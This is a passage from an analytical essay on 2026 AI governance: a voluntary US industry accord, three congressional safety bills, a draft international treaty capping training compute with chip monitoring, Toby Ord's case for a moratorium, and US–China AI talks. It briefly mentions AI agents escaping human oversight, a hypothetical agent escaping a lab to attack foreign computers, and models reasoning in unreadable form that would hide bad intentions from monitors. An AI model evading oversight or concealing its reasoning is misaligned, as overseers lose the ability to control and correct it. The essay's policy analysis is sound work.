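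Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. But he wants Congress to make that power temporary, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Two Republicans share the concern and joined two Democrats in asking the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority and provide its technical evidence, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

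### The September accord

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that the government, not the companies, should set AI safety standards (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. Independent audits should be mandatory, they wrote, because companies can limit what voluntary transparency reveals. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but thought that only legislation could make every company have them.

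On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised internal controls, monitoring by their own safety teams, outside audits and oversight by their boards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the accord did not rule out later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

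The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises remain voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

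An outside auditor could be a real improvement if it sees the company's best internal models and publishes its findings, but it couldn't stop a release. The accord therefore does little about the developer Ord had in mind, who sincerely believes the danger is small and would interpret a worrying audit based on that belief.

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed a separate order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. This is why the task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. The term covers AI in general, including ordinary systems, so it does not mean superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

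### Three bills in Congress

Binding federal rules would have to come from Congress, which had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous models.

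| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release? | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
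| Limits on the pace of capability growth? | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that researchers have described. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the administration already does, and a statute would at least let companies and the public read the rules.

Either the government or private verifiers could test AI models, and both options have drawbacks. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo from a centrist think tank, presents direct government vetting as the straightforward option, because the roles are familiar and a Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already evaluates models. But government expertise is scarce, and private verifiers may find it easier to hire specialists. Private verifiers may also be too lenient, especially if developers choose and pay them, as companies do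 with financial auditors. The original July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed part of this problem by having the government license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

SAFE AI goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Neither of the other bills addresses such research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models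 take against third parties.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June would have overridden them for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican formally behind any of the current bills, cites room for state safeguards as one of SAFE AI's attractions. She says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

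The main weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits on capability growth would probably not apply before the middle of 2028. That date is optimistic. Pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

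## Could states agree to limit advanced AI?

Even the strictest bills before Congress would bind only companies under US jurisdiction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think a developer in a third country would catch up in a couple of years. So a lasting limit would need nearly every state to take part, starting with the United States and China.

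### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four bodies that states could create. A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts reach a shared view of the opportunities and dangers, roughly as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most capable models, help countries apply them, and possibly check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to people who would otherwise lack access. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on technical safety.

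Ho and colleagues attach a condition to most of these. The Commission has to keep politics out of its findings, and the Safety Project needs access to companies' best models, which companies guard closely. Only the Governance Organization could impose limits. More speculatively, they suggest that this organization and the Collaborative might together ease rivalry between states. One way would be a trade like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

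People who want AI inspections often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. But the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises do not have to open their arsenals to it. With AI, the leading countries are the ones that most need inspecting. The nuclear system has also continued even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever signing the treaty, and North Korea signed, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they would not accept a regime that failed four times in fifty years.

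### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Scher and Barnett, who argue for a halt, wrote their draft with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft limits training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
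| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These caps are very low. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 38 times the compute the draft would allow. Companies could keep running the models they already have but could not train another on that scale.

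To enforce the caps, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The reason for that number is speed. At their theoretical maximum, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching the ban would take

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

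Real training runs are well below the maximum, so four years is more realistic. An unmonitored cluster is therefore nearly useless for breaking the upper limit, but it could break the lower one in a week or two, so the draft's protection is much weaker in the monitored range.

Police and intelligence agencies would have to find the existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. Tracking new chips is easier because few factories make them. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored sites to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant hardware could later do some of this monitoring.

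The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Better algorithms would weaken these caps, as they do any compute threshold, by reducing the compute a model needs. At the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need no approval in a little over four years. A single idea can also reduce the compute needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold. The draft therefore forbids research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating easier, but permits narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, and governments would keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

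Verification is weakest for the restrictions on research. A researcher with a good idea is easier to hide than a data centre, and whistleblower programmes work badly in countries that imprison whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it as the only way to stop capabilities from rising under a fixed cap.

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Violators would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally whatever means members chose to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The halt might last decades, until alignment researchers had a record of success over many years. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist, so they also propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

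### What Ord now wants

Ord now supports a halt too, though his proposal is less detailed. In an interview of 2 July 2026, summarised by Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argued for a moratorium on superintelligence, a US–China deal that each side can verify, and moral norms against the most reckless research.

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes after a pause unless somebody acts to stop it, while a moratorium requires the people who want to build superintelligence to persuade everyone else first. He thinks they are far from being able to do so, on grounds of both safety and legitimacy. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and he thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

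Ord doesn't know exactly where the line should be. He offers three candidates:

- **A ceiling on capability.** This targets the danger directly, but inspectors would need tests that reliably detect a model near the ceiling, ideally before a company finishes building it.
- **A speed limit on how much capabilities may rise each year.** Society would get time to adjust, though governments would have to agree on how to measure a year's progress, and a slow climb still reaches superintelligence in the end.
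- **Limits on the compute or text that AI systems may use for AI research.** These would restrain AI that improves AI. They also run into Ord's own point about inference, which is that a company's internal research can look much like ordinary customer use.

Society could still change drastically if states agreed to slow AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, described a plan for a negotiated slowdown in a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even under his plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

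In *The Precipice*, Ord warned against premature regulation and against halting technological progress altogether, and he still wants neither a ban on all AI nor an end to progress. A moratorium on one technology also fits the book's view that humanity would lose very little by waiting. He has changed his mind more about feasibility. In the book he was pessimistic about verifying AI treaties, but he now says that many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.

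Ord's example is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could threaten each other's territory, but each needed proof that the other was doing it. Eventually someone realised that crews could saw the aircraft in half on the runway and drag the halves apart with tractors, in view of the other side's spy planes. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time. For AI, he mentions physical inspections, chips that report their location, and the destruction of chips on both sides.

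The example supports his claim that verification can be simpler than people expect. But sawing up a bomber proves only that there is one fewer. Doing so was useful because each side already knew roughly how many bombers the other had, whereas Ord notes that nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Matching reductions are also harder to agree on when the stocks are unequal. Suppose one country has ten million chips and another has one million. If each destroys half a million, the larger stock goes from ten times the smaller to nineteen times. The country with fewer chips would insist on equal percentage cuts, which require a trustworthy count of each side's total. Ord's idea therefore depends on something like the chip register that Scher and colleagues propose.

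### The case against a halt

A country that keeps its promise gives its rival a reason to cheat, because whoever builds superintelligence while everyone else has stopped will have no competition. Even if the two governments solved the problem of hidden chips, one could still expel the inspectors and use the chips that everybody knew about. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of its maximum speed, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and reach 10²⁶ in about a month, which is hardly enough time for diplomats to agree on sanctions.

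Scher and colleagues know that this "breakout time" may be too short. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers chose the milder version because it lets people keep using today's AI, and they rely on close monitoring and a firm response to cheating. It is hard to see how a firm response to a nuclear power could be both quick enough and safe.

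Ord admits that a moratorium could also make the eventual race worse. Companies would keep buying chips, and developers who are now behind would catch up until many were just below the limit. If governments then lifted the moratorium, more competitors would start from the same point, with more computing power than before. A moratorium might also provoke a political backlash.

Ord replies that the opposite could happen. A long moratorium might come to seem normal, and investors would stop funding projects that nobody could legally finish. Governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment, so that the stock of chips stopped growing. This reply is fairly strong for a moratorium but weak for a pause, because anyone who knows when a pause will end has good reason to stock up on chips. Even for a moratorium, it assumes that governments maintain the ban through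 several changes of leadership while a large industry lobbies against it.

Fear of losing the AI race is another obstacle to an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins." Ord argues that racing is not a safe alternative, because if the United States came close to a technology that could disarm China's nuclear forces, China would have a strong incentive to attack before the technology was ready. This is a good argument against an open race to dominate, but it is weaker against a government that expects to win quietly or thinks AI will bring only a moderate military advantage.

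Some critics worry most about who would enforce the ban. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China alone make up the initial Executive Council, which sets overall policy and appoints the chief inspector. Anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is also presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close but much less persuasive if it is far off, since the surveillance would begin immediately. The council also approves inspections at short notice and acts by consensus, so as Article III is worded, either country could block an inspection of itself. The two would then have to rely on their own spies and satellites, as the superpowers did for much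 of the Cold War. A council of two also falls far short of Ord's standard of asking most of humanity.

### Would leaders ever want it?

Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that states have reached agreements in difficult times before. He cites the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. These are real achievements, but armies had found chemical weapons less useful than they once hoped, and the main nuclear treaty of that decade collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. The protocol against blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a closer precedent because states agreed to it before the weapons were in wide use, though they would be giving up much more by forgoing superintelligence.

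Ord expects people to change their minds as the danger becomes clearer. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be a threat. If progress is gradual, he argues, they will eventually only have to look at what existing systems can do, and leaders who fear for their own families and countries will not need philosophical arguments to be persuaded.

The argument depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. In the same interview, Ord says that AI systems which speed up AI research could compress five years of progress into one, and that society might then miss the smaller accidents that usually prompt regulation. He also thinks a deal on that kind of research may be harder to get soon than one on superintelligence. Political will would therefore probably come late in the scenario where a limit is most urgent. Ord doesn't think that scenario is the most likely. His median date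 for AI that could take over the world is 2038, with very wide uncertainty, which would leave time for diplomacy. Still, the possibility of such rapid progress is a reason to settle the technical details of verification before any state wants to sign a deal.

Moral norms could work without a treaty. Ord points out that intellectuals around 1900 widely expected societies to breed better humans once they knew how, but that almost nobody wanted to when scientists gained some of the necessary abilities. He would like AI researchers to be equally unwilling to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Today's models mostly reason in ordinary words, so developers can check their reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient, and Ord thinks that inventing one with a real performance advantage could be among the most harmful research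 ever done. He sees the beginnings of a norm, because companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning.

However, cloning a person brings little money or power, while more efficient AI brings plenty of both. Norms also don't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. The world could withstand that violation, but perhaps not one involving superintelligence. Norms seem best suited to Ord's purpose here, protecting a safety advantage that a few leading companies already share.

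### What governments have done

The United Nations has created something close to the Commission that Ho and colleagues described. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can order a country or company to do anything. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also briefed the Security Council on AI's risks.

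The talks between Washington and Beijing matter more for any limit. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first round that September as part of their trade negotiations. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

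An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese computers. A quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the US government. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

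On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. He made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

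The Shenzhen pledge is the closest the two countries have come to agreeing on a limit, but it covers how armies use AI, not how capable AI may become. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Even if they did, it would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

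Neither the US nor China has agreed to cap training, count chips or admit inspectors. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the September negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls and extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls limit Chinese AI, but the US imposes them without accepting a matching limit on its own. They also make a chip register harder to negotiate, because China would have to tell the country restricting its chip supply exactly how many chips it has.
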